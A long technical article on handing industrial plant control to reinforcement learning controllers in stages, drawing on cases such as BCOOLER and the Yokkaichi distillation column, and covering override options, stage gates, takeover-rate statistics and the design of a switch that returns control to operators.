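# Human override and shutdown of reinforcement learning controllers during gradual handover of operations

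## Reinforcement learning controllers and ways to take control back

Reinforcement learning (RL) is machine learning in which software learns what to do in each situation from the results of its own actions. An RL controller is control software whose decision rule was learned this way. Engineers have put RL controllers in charge of cooling plants, a heating network in a research factory and a distillation column at a chemical works, usually in stages. All of these systems can run without an RL controller, and the people on site need a way to switch back to that.

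Operators can take control back from an RL controller in several ways, all loosely called "turning the AI off". These have different effects in a working plant, and choosing the wrong one can make matters worse. The reasons lie in what the controller does from minute to minute and what the rest of the plant does around it.

### What the controller does every five minutes

BCOOLER is a good running example because its developers published so much detail about it. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind and Google built this RL controller for the cooling plants of large buildings and tried it at two sites with Trane, which supplies building management systems.

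The plant is a chiller plant, which makes cold water and pumps it round a building to cool the air. The water returns warmer, and chillers, which are large refrigeration machines, move its heat into a second water loop. Cooling towers outside release that heat into the atmosphere. Running the plant means deciding how cold the water should be and how many machines to run.

Every five minutes, BCOOLER received new readings, such as water temperatures, flow rates and which machines were on. Its developers had picked 50 of the 176 available readings. These 50 readings are the *state*, and the controller cannot detect a fault that shows up in none of them.

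The *action* is what the controller sends back. BCOOLER's had twelve parts. Seven were *setpoints*, which are target values that a lower-level controller holds. These were a water temperature for each of three chillers (40 to 52°F, about 4 to 11°C), a cooling tower temperature, a pump flow, a pressure difference, and a temperature for cold days when the plant can cool water without its compressors. The other five were the numbers of chillers, towers and pumps to run.

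The *reward* is a score for each step. Here it was the negative of the plant's energy use over the five minutes. For example, a step that used 40 kWh would score −40, which is higher than the −50 for a step that used 50 kWh. The score did not include comfort, so without other constraints the controller would do best by switching the whole plant off. The developers therefore added 59 limits on the actions and 24 on the readings. One of the limits on readings kept the supply water at or below 45°F (about 7°C).

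The *policy* is the rule that turns a state into an action. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes the goal of RL as a rule that responds to whatever state the process is in, unlike a timetable, which fixes the moves in advance. BCOOLER's policy was a search. At each step it generated up to 100,000 candidate actions that respected the limits on actions. Ten neural networks, which the developers retrained daily, then predicted each candidate's energy use over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value that each limited reading would reach. BCOOLER dropped a candidate if the average prediction plus one standard deviation across the networks broke a limit. For example, using illustrative figures again, if the networks predicted a peak water temperature of 44.7°F on average, with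 a standard deviation of 0.5°F, the sum of 45.2°F would be over the limit and BCOOLER would drop the candidate. It normally chose the remaining candidate with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for disagreement among the networks. About one step in twenty, it tried a promising but uncertain candidate instead, to gather data.

A limit on a reading is thus only as reliable as the prediction behind it, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee those limits. They also used ordinary rules, rather than the learned part of the system, to decide how many chillers to run, because chillers should not cycle on and off more than once every two hours and the forecast covers only 15 minutes.

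BCOOLER had a *fallback controller*, the conventional controller that runs the plant when the RL controller does not. BCOOLER's fallback was a set of if-then rules that cooling engineers call the sequence of operations. These rules ran the plant by default, and BCOOLER's commands took effect only while a switch on the building's side allowed them.

### How well it did

The two sites were a university campus and a commercial complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. For about three months at each, BCOOLER and the fallback controller ran the plant on alternate days, so that both worked in similar weather. One of the tests ran from July to November 2021, with a pause in August. Luo and colleagues discarded the two hours of data after each change of controller, when the previous controller still affected the plant, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling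 load. BCOOLER saved about 9% of the energy at one site and 13% at the other. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, assigns the lower figure to the university and the higher to the commercial complex, based on the order in which the original paper introduces them. The fallback rules were tuned before the tests, which made them a stronger baseline. The savings shrank on hot days with heavy load, when the machines were near full capacity and there was little left to optimise.

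Those percentages don't necessarily carry over to other plants. In the simulations of *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?* (2026), an RL controller that set the temperature of the condenser water (the second loop) and the number of chillers beat a well-tuned rule by only 1.3%, and it had learned roughly the same rule. Part of the gap between the two results may come from the baselines, since the rule in that study adjusted the condenser water setpoint with the weather, whereas BCOOLER's fallback controller kept it fixed.

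Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, report a worse result from a live test on a different kind of plant, the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt. Over 90 simulated days, their RL controller had cut operating costs from 8.8 to 7.2 cents per kWh. In three days on the real network, it cost slightly more than rule-based control, 8.6 against 8.3 cents, and the hot water fell short of its target temperature by 3.5 degrees on the study's measure, against 1.1 under the rules. The test was short and the starting conditions differed between the runs, but it is clear enough that the controller did worse than the rules.

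These margins matter when designing an override because operators give them up whenever they use it. At BCOOLER's sites, each hour on the fallback controller meant losing a saving of roughly a tenth. Where the margin is 1.3%, an operator who hands control back on a vague suspicion loses almost nothing.

### Where the controller sits in the plant

Engineers think of a plant's controls as a stack of layers. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with eight partner agencies, uses the common version, the Purdue model. From bottom to top, its layers are field devices, local controllers, supervisory systems for a single process, and systems for the whole site.

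The bottom layer of a chiller plant is the equipment, such as compressors, pumps, valves and sensors. The local control loops form the next layer. A chiller's own controller measures the temperature of the water leaving the machine, compares it with the setpoint, and adjusts the compressor's output until the two match. Many such loops use PID control, which corrects according to the size of the error, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. The loops run continuously and need only a setpoint from the layer above.

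The supervisory layer chooses the setpoints. BCOOLER worked at this layer, as did the rules it replaced. BCOOLER's commands still had to pass through the building management system, which ran its own safety checks and could alter a command before it reached the equipment. In most of CISA's examples at this level, AI spots early signs of faults or makes recommendations to operators, so a controller that writes the setpoints itself goes further.

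Two more layers exist for when control fails. Alarms tell an operator that something has left its normal range, and a *safety instrumented system*, which is separate, independent equipment, brings the plant to a safe state when a critical limit is crossed. ABB's *Essentials of Safety Instrumented Systems* explains that the safety system acts if the operator cannot fix the problem after an alarm. According to *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, operators in a well-designed system are usually assumed to fail to take the correct action one time in ten, and exceptional care can reduce this to about one in a hundred at best. An override that waits for a person to respond to an alarm is subject to the same failure rates, so it cannot replace the safety system. The safety system should not share sensors or software with the RL controller if the designers can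 avoid it.

Some RL controllers skip the supervisory layer and move valves directly. The best-known is at ENEOS Materials' butadiene plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. Operators there used to adjust two valves on a distillation column about every 15 minutes, according to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article sponsored by the controller's supplier, Yokogawa. In early 2022 the RL controller ran the valves for 35 days without a manual takeover, and it has since been in routine use for more than four years.

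The difference matters most when the RL controller stops. If it was setting setpoints, the local loops keep holding the last targets or take new ones from the fallback controller, but if it was moving valves, they stay where they are until someone or something moves them. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the Yokkaichi staff explain that they can stop the AI and return to the normal control system, but that the normal system had never managed to automate those two valves. After a return to normal control, someone presumably has to be there to adjust them by hand again.

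### Five ways of taking control back

An example with illustrative figures shows how much the options for taking back control differ. A building much like BCOOLER's has to keep its supply water at or below 45°F. The RL controller is running two of the three chillers, with setpoints of 44°F. The afternoon turns hotter than any day in the training data, the two chillers reach full power, and the water starts warming by 1°F an hour. The controller's predictions, which are based on milder days, still put the water just within the limit, so the third chiller stays off. An operator notices when the water is at 44.5°F.

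The operator's narrowest option is an *override*, a human command that takes precedence over the RL controller's. An override works only if the operator has diagnosed the problem correctly. Turning on the third chiller cools the water, but lowering the setpoints to 42°F has no effect because the other two chillers are already at full capacity. The RL controller also keeps issuing every command the operator has not replaced, and since its reward still favours low energy use, it may slow the pumps once there is spare cooling capacity.

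In a *takeover*, control passes from the RL controller to a person or to the fallback controller. Say the fallback rules start another chiller whenever the water has been above its setpoint for 15 minutes. The third chiller comes on a little later than it would have with the right override, but nobody had to work out what was wrong. A takeover by a person is slower and more demanding, because one operator now has all twelve decisions to make. (When a takeover happens automatically, because some set condition is met, it is a *trip*. Giving control back afterwards is *re-enabling*.)

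A *pause* is the wrong choice here, though it seems cautious. The RL controller stops issuing commands and the last ones stay in force, so only two chillers run and the water keeps getting warmer. The local loops still work, but two chillers cannot reach the target temperature. Pausing suits a plant that is steady while an engineer looks into an odd command. It would also have helped a little if the water had been warming because the RL controller kept raising the setpoints, since a pause would have stopped the increases. Pausing is riskier with a controller that moves valves, because a frozen valve does not adjust when conditions change.

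*Switching off the RL controller* stops the software, but what commands the equipment next depends on the site. At BCOOLER's sites, the plant reverted to its rules, so switching off amounted to a takeover. If the equipment instead keeps the last value it received, switching off has the same effect as a pause, and the water keeps warming while the operator believes the problem is solved. Before the RL controller goes live, whoever builds the override has to find out which of these happens.

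Finally, *plant shutdown* stops the physical process itself, including the chillers and pumps. The whole building loses cooling, which at one of BCOOLER's sites includes the apartments and the clinic. That may be the right decision for a refrigerant leak, but if the water is half a degree below its limit, a shutdown pushes it over the limit sooner, which the operator was trying to prevent.

### The usual steps of a handover

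Operators usually hand over control in stages, so that mistakes come to light while they are still cheap.

- In simulation, the RL controller acts on a computer model of the plant; ENEOS and Yokogawa built theirs from plant data, while BCOOLER's developers had no accurate simulator and learned from the real plant.
- In *shadow mode*, the RL controller computes actions on live data but nothing acts on them, and engineers can compare them with what the fallback controller did.
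- In *advisory mode*, it recommends actions and an operator decides whether to enter them, as the Yokkaichi operators did for six months.
- In *closed-loop operation* within narrow limits, its commands reach the equipment without a person approving each one, but only inside *operating limits*, the range of states and actions open to it, that engineers have drawn tighter than the plant requires.
- Then the engineers widen those limits as the evidence comes in.

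Google's data centres went through the last three of these. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe a recommendation system from 2016, then direct control within deliberately narrow limits that reduced energy savings somewhat, and a plan to widen those limits later. Rawat, finding no public primary source, does not count that system as confirmed RL, though Luo and colleagues call BCOOLER's core algorithm similar to it.

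In advisory mode, before closed-loop operation begins, the operator still has control and can ignore the controller's advice. From the first closed-loop command onward, the operator needs a working switch to take control back.

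## Handing over in stages, and why the first weeks need most caution

Plant staff know less about how their RL controller behaves in practice during the first weeks of closed-loop control than they will later, unless they change the controller or the plant. They have simulation results and perhaps some months of watching its suggestions, but almost no record of what happens when its commands take effect.

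Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, describe the same position in another industry. They observe that traditional safety engineering assumes the first unit to reach customers is already safe enough and will need no changes apart from the occasional recall. They doubt that anyone can support such a claim for systems that rely on machine learning. They propose deploying once the expected level of safety is acceptable and tolerating some uncertainty about the true level, provided that feedback from live use quickly reduces it. In a plant, this approach depends on people being able to take back control when the feedback is bad.

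### Why so little is certain at the start

BCOOLER took readings every five minutes, which gave it about 300 samples a day. The facility manager expected it to match the fallback controller within a few weeks, but two weeks of control gave it only about 4,000 samples. Its networks had to learn from these to predict 25 quantities from 62 inputs.

Luo and colleagues had several months of older data from the fallback rules, but it was of limited use because the rules were so regular that many settings hardly ever varied. Networks trained on this data learned to predict energy use from the state of the plant alone, ignoring the action. Such a network can look accurate and still be useless for choosing between actions. The developers caught the problem by changing one setting at a time, for example moving a chiller's setpoint by half a degree, and comparing the change in predicted energy use with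 what cooling engineers expected. To teach the networks the effects they still missed, the developers trained them only on data from BCOOLER's own time in control, although the rules had produced about ten times as much.

So the most useful data began to arrive only with closed-loop operation. A longer period in shadow mode would not have helped much, because the fallback controller still picks the actions, so the records have the same gap.

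The limits on an RL controller are also unfinished at this point. Before the live tests, Trane and the facility managers helped write BCOOLER's 59 limits on actions and 24 on readings. The managers had never needed such a list before. Some of the limits turned out to conflict, so at some steps no candidate action satisfied them all and control went back to the fallback rules. The developers also compared BCOOLER's decisions with those of the rules, and several times found that the rules had taken actions BCOOLER would have chosen if its limits had allowed them.

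Those mistakes were fairly harmless, since an unnecessary limit only wastes some energy. A missing limit is worse. Luo and colleagues point out that a facility manager can easily judge whether a situation breaks a rule, but cannot list every rule beforehand. A controller that searches for the lowest energy use may well find a situation nobody thought to forbid, so someone who knows the plant has to be there to recognise it.

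BCOOLER also took deliberate risks by exploring in one step out of twenty, or about 14 of the 288 steps in a day and 200 in a fortnight. In these steps it chose at random from the candidates that had passed its limits, and it favoured candidates on which its networks disagreed, though it otherwise counted disagreement against them. The check on readings used the same networks, so it was least reliable where exploration tended to go, although the extra standard deviation partly compensated. Operators who cannot tell which moves are experiments will mistake some of them for faults, so it makes sense to mark them on the operator's screen. RL controllers that finish learning in simulation and then stay fixed make no such moves, but they depend more heavily on the simulator, and the Darmstadt controller's simulated savings did not carry over to the real network.

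Operators also don't yet know how the controller normally behaves. Lademann and colleagues report that in Darmstadt the RL controller used the heat store all the time, switching it often between charging and discharging, and never ran one of the two engines that produce heat and power. The rule-based controller behaved quite differently, and they warn that such differences can put operators off even a controller that performs well. The differences also make the override harder to use. An operator who has never seen the store switch back and forth can't tell whether this is normal or a malfunction, and may take over unnecessarily or ignore a real fault.

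### Eighteen months at Yokkaichi

The butadiene column at Yokkaichi is the most complete public example of a handover that went through nearly every stage. Everything known about it, including the sponsored Control Global article, comes from the plant's owner or from Yokogawa, which sold the controller. No outside body seems to have checked the results.

The project began in August 2020, when the plant still belonged to JSR. Butadiene is a raw material for synthetic rubber, and the column separates it from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. Operators had to keep the liquid in the column at a steady level while using as much waste heat as possible in place of steam, and rain or snow could quickly upset this balance. Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, told Control Global that the team left alone the loops that conventional control already handled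 well and looked for a process that still needed frequent operator action.

Engineers trained the RL controller in a simulator of the column. According to JSR and Yokogawa's joint announcement of the field test (2022), the engineers then ran the controller against past operating data to check whether its control was stable and what it did when problems occurred. They repeated these checks with live data, and also checked whether the product would meet its specification and whether veteran operators were satisfied with the controller's instructions. If the engineers found the behaviour hard to explain, or the energy saving unclear, they trained the controller further.

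The controller then ran in advisory mode for six months. When operators accepted a valve setting it recommended, they typed it into the distributed control system, the computer system that runs the plant. If they kept making an adjustment about every 15 minutes, as they had before, they had about 17,000 chances to disagree.

Closed-loop operation ran for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Fixed rules limited what the controller could do, the plant's alarms and interlocks (automatic blocks on unsafe operations) stayed active, and the team had planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned. In that time, nobody took over manually and the column made no off-specification product.

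The operators were more nervous than those figures suggest. One of the plant's staff told Yokogawa that during the 35 days operators called his mobile phone several times to ask whether it was all right to stop the AI, because it did things with the valves that they had not thought of. They were still surprised after six months of seeing its recommendations, probably in part because they could decline an odd suggestion in advisory mode and never see where it would have led. The staff also say that a person cannot work both valves at once, as the controller does, so typing in its settings by hand would not have reproduced the way it ran the column.

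The calls also change how to read "no manual takeover". Nobody stopped the controller, but several people wanted to know if they could and believed they had to ask. A plant in this position should log every such call along with the takeovers, since both are the same kind of evidence.

After a maintenance shutdown, the test resumed in the spring of 2022 and continued for most of a year. Yokogawa (2023) reports that outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C over that time, that the column used 40% less steam than under manual control, and that ENEOS Materials then formally adopted the controller. Sakura said in 2026 that the model had caused no problems in more than four years of routine use.

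Aramco, the Saudi oil company, divided the work differently at its Fadhili gas plant. The unit there uses an amine solution to wash acid gases such as carbon dioxide and hydrogen sulphide out of natural gas, which takes a lot of steam. According to Yokogawa (2025), several RL controllers took over the unit in three phases, one section after another, until they ran its core process. The engineers had first trained the controllers in a simulator, where, according to Engineer Live's *AI agency*, they tested them against a wide range of disturbances and checked their behaviour near the operating limits. In October 2025 Yokogawa announced early results of 10 to 15% less amine and steam, about 5% less power and far fewer manual interventions, but the detailed evaluation was still under way. Neither account gives the length of the phases or says whether the controllers at first only made recommendations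 to operators.

If operators hand over one section at a time, a bad decision can at first upset only part of the unit. But the sections affect each other, and a controller that has run well beside manual control must then run beside another RL controller, so each phase brings back some of the uncertainty of the one before.

### What should move a controller forward or back

The table lists gates for the five usual stages. The gates follow practice at Yokkaichi and BCOOLER's sites where those cases provide a rule, and are otherwise based on judgement.

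| Stage | What the RL controller may do | Who can stop it | Evidence for moving on | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Act on a model of the plant | The engineers | Stable control on recorded upsets as well as ordinary days; a saving worth having; behaviour the engineers can explain | Unexplained behaviour or no clear saving: retrain |
| Shadow mode | Compute actions on live data, with no effect | The engineers | Inputs arrive complete and in the right units; the engineers understand where and why it differs from the fallback controller | Faulty inputs, steps with no permitted action, or behaviour unlike that in simulation |
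| Advisory mode | Recommend actions | Any operator, by not entering them | Every shift has worked with it; operators accept most recommendations and can say why they refused the rest; the plant responds as predicted | Refusals that cluster in one kind of weather, load or product |
| Closed loop, narrow limits | Command equipment within tight operating limits | Any operator on shift, without asking; the engineers; automatic trips | Enough quiet hours for the takeover rate the plant can accept; an explanation for every takeover; a fair range of conditions | A takeover or trip that nobody can explain, or repeated breaches of a limit |
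| Closed loop, wider limits | Command equipment within the full operating limits | The same people and trips | None needed; the engineers review it regularly | Changes to the plant or the controller, or conditions outside the record |

Shadow mode is good at finding faults in the data connection between a plant and its controller. Whitney and Melville (2025), in *Toward Trusted Onboard Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, ran an RL controller on a small satellite in orbit, where it computed actions but could not command anything. They had tested it on a ground model beforehand, but still found after launch that some readings reached the controller in the wrong columns, so it treated wheel speeds as a different measurement. Some units also differed between the satellite's data and the simulation. If the controller had been in command, it would have acted on these faulty inputs. To save bandwidth,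 Whitney and Melville sent down only the chosen actions, and then could not reliably match them to the readings behind them. The same mistake is easy to make in a plant, where the log needs to record both the actions and the readings.

Their controller would also have failed an earlier gate. In a simulated check, they varied its battery charge and wheel speed up to extremes where the right choice was obvious, and its choices looked random. After harder training, it picked the same action whatever the state. This kind of test takes very few resources, and a plant can copy it by putting the controller in a few simulated emergencies with only one sensible response.

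Advisory mode can earn money by itself, which reduces the pressure to leave it early. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* describes recommendation software, which does not appear to use RL, at Evonik's sites in Marl and Antwerp. Operators review the suggestions before they adjust anything, and at one distillation process daily steam use fell by an average of 6% after they got the software's dashboard. A pilot in Singapore by Evonik and Imubit (2026) also gives only advice, and the companies will review the results before deciding on anything further.

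Operators can also give a controller autonomy over some types of action before others. In Whitney and Melville's plan for their satellite, operators would first approve each action, then approve in advance the types of action they have come to trust, while still checking the rest. In a chiller plant, the RL controller could set water temperatures on its own while a person still confirms every chiller start.

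Gassert and Althoff (2024), in *Stepping Out of the Shadows*, go further and let the software decide which controller acts. They also call their method "shadow mode", but their RL controller does act. It learns beside an existing controller, and at each step the software carries out whichever of the two proposed actions it estimates to have the higher value. In another version, the RL controller gives the probability that its own action should go ahead. In a simple test, a point had to reach a target on a flat square, usually with an obstacle in the way. The existing controller always headed straight for the target and got stuck behind the obstacle. The RL controller learned to act mainly there, and the existing controller still chose more than 90% of the steps.

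This arrangement is attractive as a possible end point for a handover, because the conventional controller keeps everything it already does well. The difficulty is getting there, because the estimates that decide which controller acts come from the RL controller and are random at the start of training. Gassert and Althoff found that, for this reason, the version that compares values used more of the RL controller's actions early in training. In a plant, that would mean relying more on the RL controller before it has learned anything, so the gate needs a basis for its decisions other than that controller's estimates.

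### Letting a calculation decide

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) offers such a judge for the move from simulation to the real plant. It takes a finished RL controller and returns one of three verdicts: deploy, refuse, or abstain, in which case a fallback controller runs the plant.

The user first writes a "deployment contract", which sets the mix of conditions the controller must cope with, the highest acceptable failure rate and the fallback controller. The paper's tests use 70% normal conditions and 30% stressed ones, with stresses such as sensor noise, delays and drift, and set the highest acceptable failure rate at 5%. A simulated run counts as a failure if a score that combines limit violations, the worst outcomes and the recovery time falls below 0.8.

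The method then searches for the boundary between conditions the controller can handle and those it can't. It concentrates its simulated runs where the outcome is uncertain and where the conditions are likely under the contract. It needed about 152 runs per controller, compared with 185 to 320 for the other search methods. A neural network uses the results to estimate the risk that the controller will break the contract.

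This estimate might be too low, so the method adds a margin. To set the margin, Jang and colleagues ran 500 other RL controllers in fresh simulations to see whether each met the contract, and measured how far the network had underestimated the risk. The margin is large enough to cover the underestimate for about 90% of them. The method deploys a controller if the estimate plus the margin is 5% or less, refuses it if the estimate alone is above 5%, and otherwise abstains. With an illustrative margin of two percentage points, it would deploy a controller with an estimated risk of 1%, abstain at 4% and refuse at 8%.

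Jang and colleagues tried this on a simulated paper machine and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that is a common benchmark. Of the controllers that the method approved, 4.4% turned out to be unsafe, against 8.6% for the best of 14 alternatives. The method gave a definite verdict in 88.6% of cases and abstained in the rest. Without the option to abstain, the share of wrong approvals rose to 16.4%, a worse result than removing either of the other parts they tested. This suggests that reviews should allow an undecided outcome as well as "yes" and "no".

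The guarantee behind these numbers caps the average chance of approving an unsafe controller at 10% across many similar controllers, but it doesn't cap the chance for the particular one under review. Calculating the margin requires at least 50 independently trained controllers. Jang and colleagues produced their 500 by varying the training settings and random seeds, and few plants will train even 50. Most importantly, the guarantee holds only while real conditions match the contract. When Jang and colleagues shifted the test conditions by 10%, the share of wrong approvals rose to 7.2%. A 30% shift raised it to 19.4%, which regular recalibration reduced to 9.2%.

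Abstaining has its own risk, since some conventional controllers failed the same test. The failure rate was 22.3% for PID controllers and 11.2% for a cautious type that plans ahead with a model of the process. Jang and colleagues recommend that plants use their method together with shadow mode and checks on the simulator, and they list human override among the problems they have not solved. Their method should be used to decide whether a controller is ready to leave simulation, and decisions at later stages still need evidence from the plant.

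### What a quiet month proves

The evidence for moving to the next stage is usually a period when nothing went wrong, and people tend to read too much into it. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) found that in simulated landings, approving controllers on their raw success rate was overconfident. A calculation that allowed for the limited number of test landings was much more conservative about controllers near the approval threshold.

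If takeovers in a plant happen independently at a constant average rate of *r* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *n* hours is e^(−*rn*). That chance is 5% when *rn* is about 3.0, so after *n* hours without a takeover, the 95% upper bound on *r* is about 3/*n*. If the true rate were any higher, *n* hours without a takeover would happen less than 5% of the time.

The controller at Yokkaichi ran for 840 hours without a takeover, which puts the upper limit on its takeover rate at 3/840, or one every 280 hours. A controller that needed a takeover every twelve days on average would still have about a 5% chance of getting through those 35 days without one. To show that takeovers happen less than once a year, the plant needs about three years without one.

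| Quiet time | Highest takeover rate it leaves open |
|---|---|
| 1 week (168 hours) | One every 56 hours |
| 35 days (840 hours) | One every 280 hours |
| 3 months (2,190 hours) | One a month |
| 1 year (8,760 hours) | One every four months |
| 3 years (26,280 hours) | One a year |

The rule of thumb for a stage gate is that the quiet time must be three times as long as the interval between takeovers that the plant wants to demonstrate. If one takeover occurs in *n* hours, the upper bound on the takeover rate becomes about 4.7/*n* per hour. A single takeover at Yokkaichi would have raised the bound to one every 177 hours, and about 20 more days without another would have brought it back to one every 280 hours.

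The bound is an upper limit, and the actual takeover rate at Yokkaichi may well have been far lower. The bound also does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) draws this distinction for autonomous vehicles. Calculating that probability requires a Bayesian method, which starts from what the engineers believed beforehand. When there are no failures to count, the result depends heavily on those beliefs. For illustration, engineers who think that the simulation and advisory mode were equivalent to 2,000 hours without a takeover can add them to the 840, which lowers the bound to one takeover every 950 hours. With the same data, engineers who give the simulation and advisory mode no weight stay at one every 280 hours.

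The formula also rests on assumptions that a plant can easily break.

- **The rate is constant.** The 35 days at Yokkaichi fell in January and February, so they say little about a heatwave. The same goes for a controller that somebody changes during the count.
- **Quiet hours are independent pieces of evidence.** An hour that looks just like the one before adds little. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) works this out for cases such as the protection systems of nuclear reactors. An assessor who suspects that the test runs are related gets less confidence from the same number of them. Beyond a certain point more failure-free runs can even lower confidence, presumably because such a long streak starts to look like one test repeated many times. This doesn't happen if the assessor allows some chance that the software has no faults at all.
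- **People take over when they should.** If operators think that they need permission, or have stopped watching, the count stays at zero for the wrong reason.

No plant will wait three years before letting an RL controller act, so it has to go live before it can estimate the takeover rate precisely. In the meantime, it has to keep the consequences of each takeover small through narrow limits, enough staff and a separate safety system. For autonomous vehicles, this approach is called "confidence bootstrapping". *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises it as a staged deployment that contains the risk early on, while safe operation gradually tightens a cautious prediction for a limited period ahead.

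After one week without a takeover, the simple formula gives a worst-case rate of one takeover every 56 hours, which means a 65% chance that the next day passes without one. After 35 days without a takeover, the worst-case chance rises to 92%. It is reasonable to keep an engineer on site for every shift in the first situation and on call in the second.

### When to go back a stage

A good objection to focusing on the first weeks is that risk comes back later. At BCOOLER's sites, scale and dirt gradually made the chillers less efficient, until a cleaning restored them at once. Temperature sensors drifted, then jumped when someone recalibrated them. The software that turned BCOOLER's decisions into equipment commands changed several times during the live tests. Lademann and colleagues add that in industrial heating and cooling, new components or new energy tariffs may force engineers to update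 the simulator and retrain the controller. Meanwhile, the people who watched every move in the first week have gone back to other work, and some operators may have lost some of the skill they need to take over.

These later risks are real, and in one respect worse than the early ones because nobody expects them, but they don't justify relaxing in the first weeks. Each of these changes makes some of the plant's evidence out of date and puts people partly back where they were at the start, so it makes sense to return to an earlier stage for a while.

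It is hard to know how much of the evidence gathered before a change still applies afterwards. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* reviews autonomous-vehicle research that lets assessors use safe operation before a change as evidence about the changed system, assuming the change was an improvement. For a retrained RL controller, that assumption is in doubt.

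BCOOLER is an extreme case because its developers retrained it every day. Judged only on its own record, each version had at most 24 quiet hours, which leaves room for a takeover rate of 3/24 per hour, or one every eight hours. The real rate was presumably lower, since each version was probably much like the last, but somebody has to check that it was. Luo and colleagues checked each new model against a few dozen facts about the plant, such as the fact that running too many chillers at low load wastes energy. They measured how far the model's predictions strayed from these facts, averaged the errors into one score, and mainly used that score to decide whether to install the model. Passing such a check gives some reason to count yesterday's quiet hours towards today's version.

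The record at Yokkaichi is unclear. Yokogawa wrote in 2023 that the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. Its later account says that a new, more stable version started work in April 2022, after the shutdown that followed the 35 days. Both may be true, for example if there was a second shutdown. But if a new version started in April, the 840 hours belong to the earlier version, and the new one's count began at zero. Plants can avoid this confusion by logging quiet hours separately for each version of the controller.

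The following rules are a judgement drawn from these cases, since there is no settled standard.

- After routine retraining with the same inputs and limits, stay in closed-loop operation, but install only versions that pass a fixed set of tests, and keep the previous version ready. The staff at Yokkaichi work this way with the new model they are building: if it fails, they will go back to the current one.
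- After someone recalibrates a sensor or cleans a heat exchanger, narrow the limits for a few days and compare the controller's predictions with the new readings.
- After a change to the reward, the inputs, the limits or the software that passes on the commands, go back to shadow mode until the engineers have confirmed that every signal arrives as intended. Then resume with narrow limits.
- After the plant gets new equipment or a different feedstock, update the simulator, test the controller there and go through advisory mode again.
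- When the weather or the load goes beyond anything in the live record, narrow the limits or hand over to the fallback controller until it returns to familiar territory.
- After a takeover or trip that nobody can explain, go back to advisory mode until somebody can.

Going back a stage uses little extra energy, since the plant gives up only the RL controller's saving for a while, and in advisory mode it keeps some of that. The larger burden is labour, because in advisory mode at Yokkaichi someone has to set two valves every 15 minutes, day and night. If the plant has reassigned those operators because the controller was doing the job, it can no longer go back a stage when it needs to, so managers should decide who would do the work before they reassign anyone.

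## Designing the switch that returns control to people

Plant staff can plan a return to an earlier stage days in advance, but an operator who stops trusting the RL controller during a night shift may have only minutes. That operator has to rely on a switch that engineers installed before the controller's first closed-loop command. This main switch should hand control to the fallback controller if that controller can do the job, and otherwise to a person. Plant shutdown needs a separate device, because an operator who only doubts the software has no reason to stop the chillers.

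### What the switch has to do

Seven requirements cover most of what can go wrong. They are based partly on two published designs and European machinery rules, and partly on judgement.

An operator should be able to take control back with one action that covers everything the RL controller commands. Each BCOOLER action had twelve parts, and if an operator had to release them one at a time, a missed one could leave the RL controller setting the pump flow while the fallback rules decided how many chillers to run. A cover over the button or one confirmation click is enough protection against accidents, because an accidental takeover wastes only a little energy. Re-enabling the RL controller can take more steps.

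The switch should be where the operator already works, next to the alarms and the plant display. If it is inside the supplier's own software, the operator has to find another computer, log in and remember which page has the button. Some buildings have both a plant room and a remote operations centre, and each needs a switch. Either switch should be able to end RL control, but only one place at a time should be able to start it, or two people may undo each other's decisions.

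A person's command must outrank every command from the RL controller for as long as the person wants. Otherwise the RL controller replaces the override at its next step. For example, suppose an operator lowers a chiller's setpoint to 42°F at 14:01 and the RL controller sends 44°F at 14:05. The override has lasted four minutes, and the operator, who saw 42°F on the screen and moved on, may never notice.

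The switch must also work when the RL software has crashed, its server is down or the network has failed. These are some of the most likely reasons to use it, and a stop button that works by sending a message to the RL software would fail in all three cases.

Everyone in the control room should be able to see who is in control. If the display is wrong, an operator may wait for the fallback rules to start another chiller while the RL controller is still running the plant. The display should show the source of the commands the equipment is using. A lamp that lights up when someone presses the button doesn't show whether control has changed. Plants that split the work between the RL controller and a person need a separate indication for each part.

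The plant's control system should automatically record every change of control, including the time, the person or automatic condition that triggered it, and the readings and commands at that moment. Without this record, engineers can't count the hours between takeovers or work out what the controller was doing. CISA and its partners also recommend that logs identify the AI separately from people and ordinary machines. If the RL controller uses an operator's login, the log won't show which of the two lowered a setpoint.

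An operator should be able to take control back without giving a reason or getting anyone's permission. In a real emergency, phone calls like those at Yokkaichi would use up time, and so would a form that demands a reason before the switch works. The switch should act first and then ask for the reason, which only a person can supply. It should offer a few common reasons and a box for comments, which the operator can fill in by the end of the shift. Managers should also put in writing that nobody will be criticized for a takeover that turns out to be unnecessary.

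Operators might use such an easy switch too often. Where a good fallback controller exists, this does little harm, and engineers can learn from frequent takeovers which behaviour they haven't explained well enough. Unnecessary takeovers are a bigger problem at a plant like Yokkaichi, where someone has to go back to operating the valves by hand each time. Even there, a needless takeover wastes some steam and labour, while a late one can spoil the product.

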